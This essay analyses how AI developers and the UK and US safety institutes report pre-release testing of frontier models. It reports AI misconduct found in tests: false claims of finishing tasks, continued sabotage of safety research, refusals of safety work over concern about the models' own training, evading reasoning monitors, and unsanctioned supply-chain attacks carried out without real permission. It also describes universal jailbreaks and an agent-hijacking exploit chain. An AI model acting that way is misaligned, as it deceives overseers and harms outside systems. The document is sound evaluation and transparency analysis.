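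OpenAI's account of UK AISI's cyber tests is much more useful. With five tries at each of the institute's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% ± 12.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 71.4% ± 19.8%. With one try, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% ± 15.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% ± 19.2%.

OpenAI left out the number of tasks and the meaning of the error margins, but a reader can work out both. If each task counts as either solved or unsolved, a standard formula for a 95% margin is

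margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / (n − 1) )

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. Suppose there were 21 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 19. Then p is 90.5% and the margin is 12.9 percentage points. If GPT-5.4 solved 15 of the 21, p is 71.4% and the margin is 19.8 points. Both pairs match the card exactly, so UK AISI almost certainly used 21 expert tasks, and GPT-5.5 solved four more than GPT-5.4 did. With so few tasks, some of that improvement could be luck. The two ranges, roughly 78% to 100% and 52% to 91%, overlap a good deal.

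OpenAI reported that UK AISI considered GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on these narrow tasks, though with a lead within the margin of error.

The institute also tested GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range imitated a company's network and required 32 steps, which UK AISI estimated would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had never completed it, and the best result by any model was three out of ten. The difference between one and three is weak evidence of a difference in ability, because a model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time.

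OpenAI also included UK AISI's judgement that the result may indicate that GPT-5.5 can attack small company networks with weak security, without human help, once the attacker has access. UK AISI noted that its ranges lack many features of real networks, such as defensive tools, and that GPT-5.5 had failed on a separate range simulating an industrial control system. However, UK AISI had limited each attempt to 50 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on the narrow tasks and 100 million on the ranges, and performance was still improving up to those limits. The model might therefore do better for an attacker with more money to spend.

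Just before the institutes' cyber results, OpenAI summarised tests by Irregular, a private company that tests models' hacking abilities and works with their developers. GPT-5.5 succeeded 98% of the time on simulated network attacks, 92% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 54% on evading detection. On CyScenarioBench, a harder set of long scenarios, it solved 7 out of 11, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4. The average success rate rose from 9% to 26%, and the average cost of a success fell by a factor of 2.7. Neither institute's passage covers cost, which matters a great deal to a criminal deciding whether to use a model. However, OpenAI gave no error margins for Irregular's results.

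Irregular also reached the firmest conclusion. It found that GPT-5.5 gives "significant uplift" to novice or moderately skilled attackers in tasks such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and can help highly skilled ones too. Irregular found limits in areas such as operational security, which includes hiding one's tracks.

CAISI's experts tried the same kinds of task and saw a marginal increase over an earlier model. Irregular was describing how much the model helps people, so the two findings could both be right, since the earlier model may already have helped them a lot. The two short paragraphs on CAISI don't give outsiders enough detail to tell.

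OpenAI published unflattering results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. It therefore seems unlikely that CAISI's figures are missing because OpenAI was generally reluctant to publish outsiders' results. My best guess is that the restriction came from CAISI or from the terms of its work with OpenAI, but the card gives no reason.

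### The jailbreak that UK AISI could not re-test

In OpenAI's PDF of the card, UK AISI's capability tests are on page 33, and its most worrying result, from a safeguard test, is on page 42. In six hours of expert red-teaming, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model was acting as an agent over several turns.

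OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards, but the version it gave UK AISI had "a configuration issue", so the institute could not verify whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 without that confirmation. It did not report whether it had considered waiting, or how many queries the jailbreak had worked on.

In the next paragraph, about other outside red-teamers, OpenAI wrote that the launch safeguards blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks "from these campaigns". That sentence covers only the other red-teamers' campaigns, though someone skimming the page could easily think it included UK AISI's jailbreak. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the failed check. It could have mentioned the updates and left the check out, and readers of the card would have had no way of knowing.

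### What a reader can check

Readers can partly check a summary that includes numbers. From the GPT-5.5 card, they can work out the number of expert tasks using the error margins, and compare the institute's results with OpenAI's own. OpenAI counted one of its simulated networks as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 tries. UK AISI's company network would count as a pass under that rule, even though GPT-5.5 failed nine out of ten attempts. OpenAI's headline pass rate of 93% could therefore include networks on which the model usually failed.

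The methods are mostly unavailable. In their report on the upgraded Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI included appendices on how many messages the model exchanged before submitting an answer and how long its tools took to run. They also explained how US AISI had developed its automated grader and printed the grader's prompt, so another researcher could try the same prompt and dispute the grades. There is no such material from either institute for GPT-5.5, and CAISI's tests are not even named.

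OpenAI also didn't say how long the institutes had for testing. It did say that SecureBio, a non-profit, tested the model's biology abilities from 2 to 9 April. It added that SecureBio's versions differed slightly from the released one and that the group planned to repeat its tests. It wrote only that CAISI and UK AISI had a "representative" version.

OpenAI also did not name the model that had beaten GPT-5.5 on single tries at the expert tasks, or the model that had completed the company network three times out of ten. The only models it named for comparison in this passage were its own. In the Opus 5 card, UK AISI's named comparisons are likewise all with other Anthropic models. UK AISI tests both companies' models and is unusually well placed to compare them, but readers can't make that comparison from either card. The institutes may also prefer to leave competing models unnamed, since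 they did not name the American models in their own report on Kimi K3.

Above all, readers of a system card can't see what the developer left out. If UK AISI had found a second universal jailbreak and OpenAI had decided not to mention it, the card would look the same. Only the institute could reveal such an omission, which is why its own accounts of testing Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra are valuable.

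Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads most system cards, reviewed this one in *GPT 5.5*. He found it "stingy" next to Anthropic's recent cards, though he thought it still had good information. His complaint was about the whole card, but it fits the CAISI passages well and the UK AISI cyber passage hardly at all.

### The institute's own words in the Opus 5 card

In its card for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026, Anthropic printed what UK AISI wrote instead of paraphrasing it. It had given the institute early versions of the model for open-ended testing "at their discretion", and it described the text the institute sent back as "reproduced verbatim".

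The cyber text covers three ranges. Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones", a company network, in eight of ten attempts. On "Doing Life", a similar network with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model. It did not complete "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system. UK AISI concluded that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access, but drew "no strong conclusion" about industrial systems. UK AISI also listed limits of the ranges, including the absence of human defenders responding to the attack.

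In a separate text on alignment, UK AISI reported on whether Opus 5 would sabotage AI safety research. In one test, it put Opus 5 in the middle of a task in which the model had apparently begun such sabotage, to see whether it would continue. Opus 5 did so in 2 of 1,482 samples, or 0.1%, compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5, an Anthropic model released the month before. But Opus 5 could also tell the tests from real use when asked, picking correctly 95% of the time in one comparison, so it might have behaved well because it recognised a test. UK AISI wrote that it "cannot be confident" that good results reflect behaviour in real use.

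The verbatim text matters because the card's executive summary describes Opus 5's cyber abilities differently. In the summary, Anthropic listed UK AISI's range tests alongside five other cyber evaluations and wrote that testing showed Opus 5's cyber abilities "fall short of Mythos 5". UK AISI had found that Opus 5 performed "similarly to Mythos 5".

Anthropic had good grounds for its overall view. In a test of writing attacks on the Firefox browser, Opus 5 produced a full working exploit in 131 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5 in 221. The institute's ranges measure a different skill, moving through a network using known kinds of weakness. But the summary does not indicate that the government's result differed from Anthropic's, though readers can find this in the institute's text on page 43.

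Anthropic printed UK AISI's text verbatim but did not explain whether the institute had sent it other findings or whether the company had commented on drafts. The institute used methods from joint research with Anthropic to make its tests more realistic. This probably improved the tests, but it means the company knew more about them than an outsider would. The card has no UK AISI section on safeguards. Anthropic relied on contractors for outside attacks on its cyber safeguards, and one of them spent about 100 hours and completed one of the example tasks.

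### The case for release-day summaries

The best argument for putting the institutes' findings in a system card is that customers can read them sooner. The joint reports of 2024 came out after many customers had probably decided whether to use the models. With GPT-5.5, a security team could read about the six-hour jailbreak and the failed check on the day the model was released.

A card also puts the institutes' results beside the developer's own tests and its reasons for releasing the model. Anthropic (2026), in the card for Mythos 5 and its more restricted version Fable 5, wrote that outside testers' input contributes to its risk assessments and launch decisions. A card could show what that input was, but its effect on those decisions is usually hard to see. Of the passages in the table, only the one on UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 describes the developer changing something after an institute's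 finding.

Developers could fix most of the weaknesses fairly easily. They can print the institute's text, as Anthropic did for Opus 5, and can add to a card after release. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 has a dated list of corrections, and OpenAI revised the GPT-5.5 card the day after launch to describe safeguards for customers who build on the model. OpenAI could also add the result of a later UK AISI check or a link to the institute's own report.

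## The September 2025 posts on safeguard testing

A developer can also report the institutes' work outside a system card, after the model is on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this on 12 September 2025, in blog posts about how CAISI and UK AISI had tested their safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) covers a separate project with each institute. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers both institutes' attacks on one set of defences, the company's classifiers.

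OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the September 2025 posts describing how government testers got past the companies' safeguards. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI had written their own account of how they got past Claude's refusals.

### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse the web and operate a computer on a user's behalf, including on websites where the user has logged in. An attacker who took control of it could do a lot of damage.

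OpenAI gave CAISI's team early access to the product, which helped them understand how it was built. The team later attacked the released version and found two new vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI, a sophisticated attacker could, under certain circumstances, have used them to control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites.

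CAISI first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. It then combined them with agent hijacking, a known type of attack in which material an agent reads, such as a web page, takes over its behaviour. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. It reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

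This is the most informative passage in either post. OpenAI named the product and the institute, explained what an attacker could have done, and gave a success rate that it could easily have left out. But it did not say how many tries the rate was based on. If CAISI succeeded in five of ten tries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. If it succeeded in 50 of 100, the range would narrow to about 40% to 60%.

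OpenAI also left out the dates. CAISI was attacking the released version, so the flaws were probably in a product that customers were using. OpenAI did not say how long the flaws had been there or whether it had checked if anyone else had exploited them.

It's also unclear how much the fix covered. The attack was a chain, so OpenAI could have broken it by repairing the two software flaws without solving hijacking in general, which is much harder. OpenAI had published its own tests of how well the model resists malicious instructions planted in what it reads in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The model ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions in its visual browser but resisted only 67% of attempts to make it fetch and leak sensitive information. These tests covered the model alone, without the product's other defences. "Fixed" therefore probably means this particular attack stopped working.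 OpenAI did not say whether CAISI had retried it.

### UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards

The British project was longer. In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping someone make a biological weapon, and it continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5, OpenAI's new main model, in August.

These safeguards have several layers. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier then checks whether a conversation is about biology, and if it is, a slower monitor determines whether the user sees the answer. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology conversations, and the monitor caught 84% of the harmful content in a deliberately difficult set of examples. OpenAI also reviews suspicious accounts and bans some of them. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks that could get past all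 the automated layers.

OpenAI gave the institute a lot of help:

- prototypes of the safeguards, and versions of the models with some guardrails removed
- the company's internal policy on biological misuse
- the monitor's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before deciding
- test set-ups with selected protections, including account bans, switched off

The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems, which UK AISI found by hand and with automated methods. Others described configuration flaws that let harmful material into or out of the system without triggering moderation.

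OpenAI wrote that it "triaged" all of the reports, or sorted them by urgency. It said some led to product fixes, some to changes in how it enforced its policies, and some to more training for its classifiers. It did not say that every report led to a fix.

### What OpenAI had already disclosed that summer

The two system cards from the summer contain less about how OpenAI and UK AISI worked together but more about how often UK AISI's attacks succeeded. In the ChatGPT Agent card of 17 July, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. UK AISI first attacked o3, an earlier model, with an earlier version of the safeguards. The seven attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had patched all seven and planned to give UK AISI the updated system for further testing, so UK AISI had apparently not tested the final set of patches when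 the product went on sale.

In the GPT-5 system card in August, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found several new jailbreaks that got past the model's own refusals without making its answers worse. The monitor flagged the resulting answers, but one jailbreak got past every layer of the biological safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it "is being patched", so the company was releasing its main model before the fix was complete.

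The September post does not mention this jailbreak. It may be among the dozen or so reports, and OpenAI may well have fixed it by then, but the company did not say. The three counts cannot be combined, because the July card counts universal attacks, the August card mentions "multiple" jailbreaks and singles out one, and the September post counts reports, which could each contain several attacks or none. Someone who read only the post would not learn that UK AISI had beaten the whole system at least once after OpenAI patched the first seven attacks.

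CAISI's work on biology is even harder to follow. According to the July card, CAISI also had early access to test the biological safeguards. According to the August card, CAISI had evaluated GPT-5's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, as well as its safeguards, under a newly signed agreement. Neither card contains a result from CAISI, and in September OpenAI described only CAISI's work on agent security. CAISI may have found nothing wrong with the biological safeguards, or it may have found problems that OpenAI chose not to publish.

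### The attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's post is about its Constitutional Classifiers, which it began using to protect Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how they work. Anthropic first wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of its models into those that are prohibited, those that are clearly acceptable, and those that could be acceptable but are close to dangerous. It used this document to generate example conversations, then trained language models on them to act as classifiers. The classifiers check Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block harmful content. At first they covered only biological weapons.

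Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of the classifiers and kept supplying newer ones. It also provided models with every level of protection from none to full, details of the safeguards' design, a list of known vulnerabilities, and the specific requests that its policy prohibits. The testers could see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a failed attempt had come close, while ordinary users learn only whether a message got through.

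The testers found five kinds of weakness, including hidden instructions that misled the early classifiers and disguised harmful requests that the classifiers did not recognise. The most serious seems to have been a universal jailbreak that evaded Anthropic's standard detection methods. Anthropic decided to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of patching that one attack.

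That sounds like the right response, but it also suggests that the problem was deep and may have taken a while to solve. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, published in May 2025, estimated that the company could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that changes to the architecture would take weeks to months. If the testers found this jailbreak after a release, the weakness could have remained for weeks to months, although a temporary patch might have covered it. Anthropic wrote that the testers had found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment, but it did not say when they found each one.

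OpenAI credited each finding to one institute, but Anthropic mostly referred to "government red-teamers" and did not say whether CAISI or UK AISI found each of the five weaknesses.

Almost none of this was public before September. Anthropic did not mention the classifiers when it discussed the institutes in the Opus 4 system card. It referred to tests with unnamed "external partners" in the summary of its May safeguards report.

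Anthropic's statements about government testing of Claude Opus 4.1, which it released in August, are confusing. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* says that Anthropic conducted no new pre-deployment evaluations with government partners, because the model was only a small improvement on Opus 4. In a September post, Anthropic wrote that both institutes had evaluated its classifiers "on models like Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 prior to deployment". Both statements could be true, since the first comes from a chapter on dangerous capabilities and the second is about safeguards. But anyone who read the card in August would reasonably have concluded that neither government had tested anything new before the release.

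### Fixes without failure rates

In both posts, nearly every weakness comes with a response from the company. The table lists the main findings.

| Company | Weakness | Success rate | Company's stated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, combined with hijacking | About 50% | Fixed within one business day |
| OpenAI | Universal jailbreaks against the biological monitoring | None given | Made the monitoring more robust and measured it against them |
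| OpenAI | Configuration flaws that bypassed moderation | None given | Changed the product to fix them |
| Anthropic | Hidden instructions | None given | Patched |
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreak that avoided standard detection | None given | Restructured the safeguards |
| Anthropic | Harmful requests in disguised form | None given | Improved detection |
| Anthropic | Obfuscation tailored to Anthropic's defences | None given | Made targeted improvements to filters |
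| Anthropic | Universal jailbreak refined by an automated system | None given | "Using to improve our safeguards" |

The last row covers the final item in Anthropic's list. The testers had recently used an automated system to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic described its response in the present tense and did not say that the jailbreak had stopped working, so it may still have worked on the day of the post.

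The other responses also vary in strength. Saying that a flaw has been "patched" is a fairly definite claim, but a company that says it has improved its filters may have stopped every version of an attack or only some of them. For disguised requests, Anthropic claimed that its systems can now block harmful content "regardless of encoding method". Text can be encoded in endless ways, so this is a very strong claim, and Anthropic gave no test results to support it.

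*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that once OpenAI had fixed the flaws that outside testers reported in ChatGPT Agent, readers could no longer tell how hard it would be to find new ones. Suppose testers find seven flaws and the developer fixes all seven. The system is now secure if those were the only flaws, but if there were seventy, the testers could probably find another seven next month. The list of fixes would look the same in both cases.

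OpenAI had patched all seven universal attacks by 17 July, but in August it reported another that beat every layer of its safeguards. This is slight evidence that there were more universal attacks to find. Although the model had changed, the monitoring was largely the same, since OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that it was using the same monitoring models as for ChatGPT Agent.

A more useful figure would be how long a skilled tester takes to find the next universal jailbreak. OpenAI came close to providing this in September, when it wrote that towards the end of the most intensive period such attacks required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. That would be progress if the attacks were harder to find than in May, but OpenAI did not say how many hours they took in either period. It did mention more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards, and referred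 readers to the two system cards for the results.

Nothing in the September post gives readers an idea of how strong the tested safeguards were. There are good reasons to keep the details of an attack secret, but they apply much less to a success rate or a number of hours, and Anthropic has published such figures elsewhere. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. For the next generation, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An attack might still have worked on some of the eight.

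A single overall success rate is hard to interpret when the safeguards change every week, but the companies could still have reported how long UK AISI needed in the first round and the last.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, was happier with what OpenAI disclosed. Its paper *Risky Business* praised the ChatGPT Agent card and its outside red-teaming for "valuable transparency into both capabilities and limitations". The praise is reasonable for the card, which gives a count of UK AISI's universal attacks, but it would fit the September posts less well.

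### The sentence about "UK AISI's view"

OpenAI wrote that, in UK AISI's view, the safeguards of the full moderation system "were substantially strengthened" during the collaboration. It did not quote the institute or link to a document in which the institute expressed this view.

The opinion is plausible after months of testing and repair, but it only compares the safeguards with how they were in May. Safeguards can improve a lot and still fail against a capable attacker. OpenAI's post doesn't include a judgement from UK AISI on whether the biological safeguards would stop determined actors, though the institute had given one for Claude's safeguards in 2024.

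It's also hard to tell where the institute's opinion ends. OpenAI went on to describe how difficult universal attacks had become, and concluded that its monitoring would probably flag anyone developing one and eventually lead to a ban. This could be UK AISI's view or OpenAI's own. OpenAI had already made the same argument about flags and bans in the GPT-5 card without attributing it, so that argument is probably at least partly the company's. A hurried reader could easily take the whole paragraph as a government assessment.

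The paragraph also contains some bad news, because if universal attacks "required sophisticated techniques" near the end of the period, UK AISI was presumably still finding them.

### Does special access make the failures less alarming?

OpenAI reassured readers that some of the failures UK AISI found would be "much more difficult" for malicious users to reach, because the institute had tools and information that real attackers lack and OpenAI had switched off account bans for it. Anthropic gave its testers similar access but presented it as a lesson in how to test well, without using it to play down the results.

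The GPT-5 card contains some support for OpenAI's argument, because testers with less access did worse:

- FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 80 hours attacking the model over a week. It found one possible way past the monitoring, but the answers became much worse.
- OpenAI hired 19 people with PhDs in biology fields, who reported 46 possible jailbreaks after about 380 hours. Only three of the reports contained specific information that OpenAI considered useful for developing a weapon, and the monitor would have blocked it.
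- People using Gray Swan's red-teaming platform made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good jailbreak reports. OpenAI checked 60 examples. The monitor would have blocked 58, and the other two turned out to be grading errors.

UK AISI was the only tester in the card whose jailbreak got past every safeguard layer and, apparently, still produced good answers. Access probably helped, but the institute also had specialist staff and about three months, while FAR.AI had a week. It's therefore impossible to say how much of the difference came from access.

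However, a few skilled outsiders beat an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers without the inside information that the institutes later received. Anthropic had invited the public to attack the classifiers, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first question, four did so on all eight. Anthropic estimated that the four needed an average of 50 hours each, and that none needed less than 33. They got feedback on the quality of their answers, which a real attacker would not, and those answers were usually less detailed than an unprotected model's.

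Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed might be weaker than the ones in the challenge, because they were smaller and the company wanted them to block fewer harmless requests. Its product might therefore have been easier to attack, although Anthropic also had other defences.

OpenAI's argument also relies on account bans, which UK AISI's tests could not evaluate because OpenAI had switched them off. The best evidence on bans is in the ChatGPT Agent card. For two days, OpenAI sent red-teamers' traffic to its normal review process, and its staff reviewed and banned all the active accounts. This is encouraging, but OpenAI did not report how long the bans took. An attacker could also use several accounts, though OpenAI says it has measures to prevent this. Banning the right account is harder when other companies build products on GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledged that it can struggle to tell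 whether the company or one of its users is responsible for a suspicious request.

Even if bans work well, they mainly stop people still developing an attack. Once someone has a universal jailbreak, others can copy it without repeating the work. For this reason, Anthropic considers publicly available universal jailbreaks the most important threat to its safeguards. The main concern is whether even one person finds one, and the people most likely to are much more skilled and patient than a typical criminal.

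OpenAI is probably right that UK AISI found the weaknesses faster than an outsider would have. That is reassuring about amateurs, but much less so about a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded group. It also offers little reassurance about CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent. CAISI had early access to learn how the product worked, but it attacked the version customers were using, and OpenAI did not list any special tools or disabled protections for that test.

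### The institutes' own notices

UK AISI's notice of 13 September, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is four short paragraphs long and contains no findings. In it, the institute introduces its team, welcomes the companies' posts and directs readers to them.

UK AISI's post mainly confirms that both companies provided the "in-depth model access" it needed, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. It does not repeat the opinion that OpenAI had attributed to the institute. This doesn't mean the institute disagreed, since it would hardly have recommended a post that misrepresented it. But the institute could have confirmed in one sentence that OpenAI's safeguards had become much stronger, or added that they still had serious weaknesses. Because it did neither, the public has only OpenAI's account of what the institute thought.

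The American notice, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), came out on 25 September, almost two weeks after the posts. It is three paragraphs long and begins with President Trump's AI Action Plan, under which CAISI was to help American developers protect the private sector from security risks. It contains no findings and does not mention the attack on ChatGPT Agent, which was probably CAISI's most impressive work that summer.

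NIST partly endorsed the companies' account. It described the posts as covering "concrete security improvements" that resulted from CAISI's work. It would have been equally accurate to say that they covered two governments repeatedly breaking the safeguards of leading AI products. NIST also wrote that CAISI had completed its work in partnership with UK AISI, although OpenAI had described two separate projects, CAISI's on agent security and UK AISI's on biology.

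### How the press reported the testing

Since the notices contained no findings, journalists had to rely on the companies. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* is based on the two posts and quotes nobody from either institute. The only outside expert it quotes is a PhD student at New York University who thought commercial models were getting harder to jailbreak.

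CyberScoop covered the bad news too. Its subheading refers to "an array of previously undiscovered vulnerabilities", and it reported the 50% success rate without mentioning the one-day fix. But it made mistakes that a source at CAISI could have corrected. It wrote that OpenAI's engineers first believed the flaws were unexploitable, whereas OpenAI had attributed that belief to CAISI. It also wrote that the companies had given the governments access to training data, which neither company had claimed.

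A digest by the law firm Burges Salmon follows the companies' accounts more closely and puts each finding next to its fix. It also makes OpenAI's account slightly more positive. OpenAI had written that some of UK AISI's reports led to one kind of fix and some to another, but the digest describes "over a dozen vulnerabilities leading to" fixes, which suggests that OpenAI dealt with all of them.

The same thing had happened with the ChatGPT Agent card in July. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* describes how red-teaming helped turn the product's vulnerabilities "into a fortress". It reports that OpenAI patched all seven of UK AISI's attacks before launch, but omits that the institute still had to test the updated system. It also credits the seven attacks first to 16 researchers with PhDs and later to UK AISI.

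VentureBeat also presented the agent's resistance to data theft as an improvement, from 58% to 67% on one test. The 58% was the score of the older of two versions of Operator, OpenAI's previous browsing agent. The newer version had scored 75%, so ChatGPT Agent did worse than that version on this test. OpenAI included the 75% score in its own card, but VentureBeat left it out of its story.

Journalists were still using the posts as a source a year later. When Anthropic withheld a new model from UK AISI's pre-release testing in September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* used Anthropic's 2025 description to explain what the institute's testers had been able to see. UK AISI had published a paper on safeguard weaknesses under its own name that February.

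## Cases where the developer and the UK institute both gave an account

UK AISI has regularly published posts about named OpenAI and Anthropic models since November 2025. The developers have written about some of the same tests, so readers can compare the two accounts. The numbers might differ, or they might match while one account uses a more flattering comparison, leaves the result out of its summary, or uses a milder word.

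Most of the posts are about hacking and alignment. The AI Security Institute's list for spring 2026 includes cyber tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. In the newest report, UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, both models broke into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. No title or summary up to late October indicates that a post reports whether a named American model could help someone make a biological weapon. The institute withheld its findings on that subject in 2024.

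### Sabotage tests on Claude models

On 26 November 2025, UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reported on Anthropic's Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. The post is about whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would secretly damage work meant to make future models safer, for example by weakening a guardrail or putting a subtle bug into a monitoring tool.

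Staff built the simulated workplace on top of Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic. To check how realistic it was, they took real tasks that people at UK AISI had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and ran summaries of them through the simulation. The models could not reliably tell these sessions from the real ones, but they could still tell the safety tests from ordinary work because of the tasks themselves.

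UK AISI found no sabotage by any of the three Claude models. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with certain safety research tasks, partly, they said, because they were concerned about being involved in their own training. The institute warned that its tests might not catch a sophisticated model that sabotaged work only when confident of success. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, an anonymous summary, reports that the institute later tested four more Claude models, including Mythos Preview, and again found no unprompted sabotage.

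In its card for Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported no new pre-deployment evaluations with government partners. The November post is consistent with that, since UK AISI described only its Opus 4.5 version as pre-release.

Two system cards later covered the same kind of test. Anthropic printed the institute's own text in its card for Opus 5, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included a short list of findings. OpenAI reported that Astra never sabotaged safety research unprompted and very rarely refused to help with it. On this subject, the content depended little on who wrote it. All three texts warn that a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI left out the warning about a model that waits until it is confident of success, but noted that the institute had tested only "a small band of undesired behaviors".

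The institute's own wording has changed slightly. In November it reported "no instances" of sabotage in three models. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a 2026 version covering four models, reports "no confirmed instances". The addition of "confirmed" may mean that at least one case was ambiguous.

These comparisons are an easy test, though, because neither company had a reason to soften a finding of no sabotage.

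### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 UK AISI published its pre-deployment cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview. It reported continued improvement on narrow hacking challenges and "significant improvement" on multi-step simulated attacks. Tech Jack Solutions, a secondary source, says the model's April result on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, was three completions in ten attempts.

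In OpenAI's card, an unnamed model beat GPT-5.5 on this network. That model was almost certainly Mythos Preview, because the figures match and the AI Security Institute described GPT-5.5 as the second model to finish one of its ranges.

By May the April results were out of date. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explained that the institute had since received a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model. This version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", the simulated industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

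Luck could explain the rise from three successes to six. If two equally good versions had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. But the first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

A system card published at release can't include a result like this unless the developer adds it later. UK AISI concluded that later iterations of a model can change estimates of what AI can do, even without a new release. But it did not say whether Anthropic's customers were using the newer checkpoint, which a company worried about attacks would most want to know.

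In the May post, UK AISI also reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, whereas OpenAI had reported one in ten. UK AISI did not explain the difference. It may have run new attempts, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

UK AISI compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on one scale, called a time horizon, whereas the GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 cards each named only one company's models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a human expert that long.

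In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five of them. The institute estimated that each of these tasks would take an expert more than eight hours.

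The institute cautioned that its cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt understates what the models can do. It also cautioned that its estimates of how long the longest tasks take experts could be too high or too low, because few experts had timed themselves on them. These caveats are more helpful than the vaguer ones in the 2024 summaries.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a short summary for general readers, the *Safety overview* (2026). One of its seven points is that Astra is better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at "staying within its authorized scope". Another is that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning, at least when someone instructs it to. OpenAI qualified this by saying that, in its alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The *Safety overview*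 does not mention UK AISI.

On 28 September the institute published a post with a much less reassuring title, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026). The institute had found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

OpenAI disclosed the attacks in section 8.8 of its system card. They were in the news by 4 September, when Gooding wrote about them for the software security company Socket in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

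For its test, the institute gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge, a history of failed attempts, and what looked like an accidental internet connection. Other language models simulated the results of everything Astra did, so it could not reach any real system. According to the card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), but in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often asked for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%).

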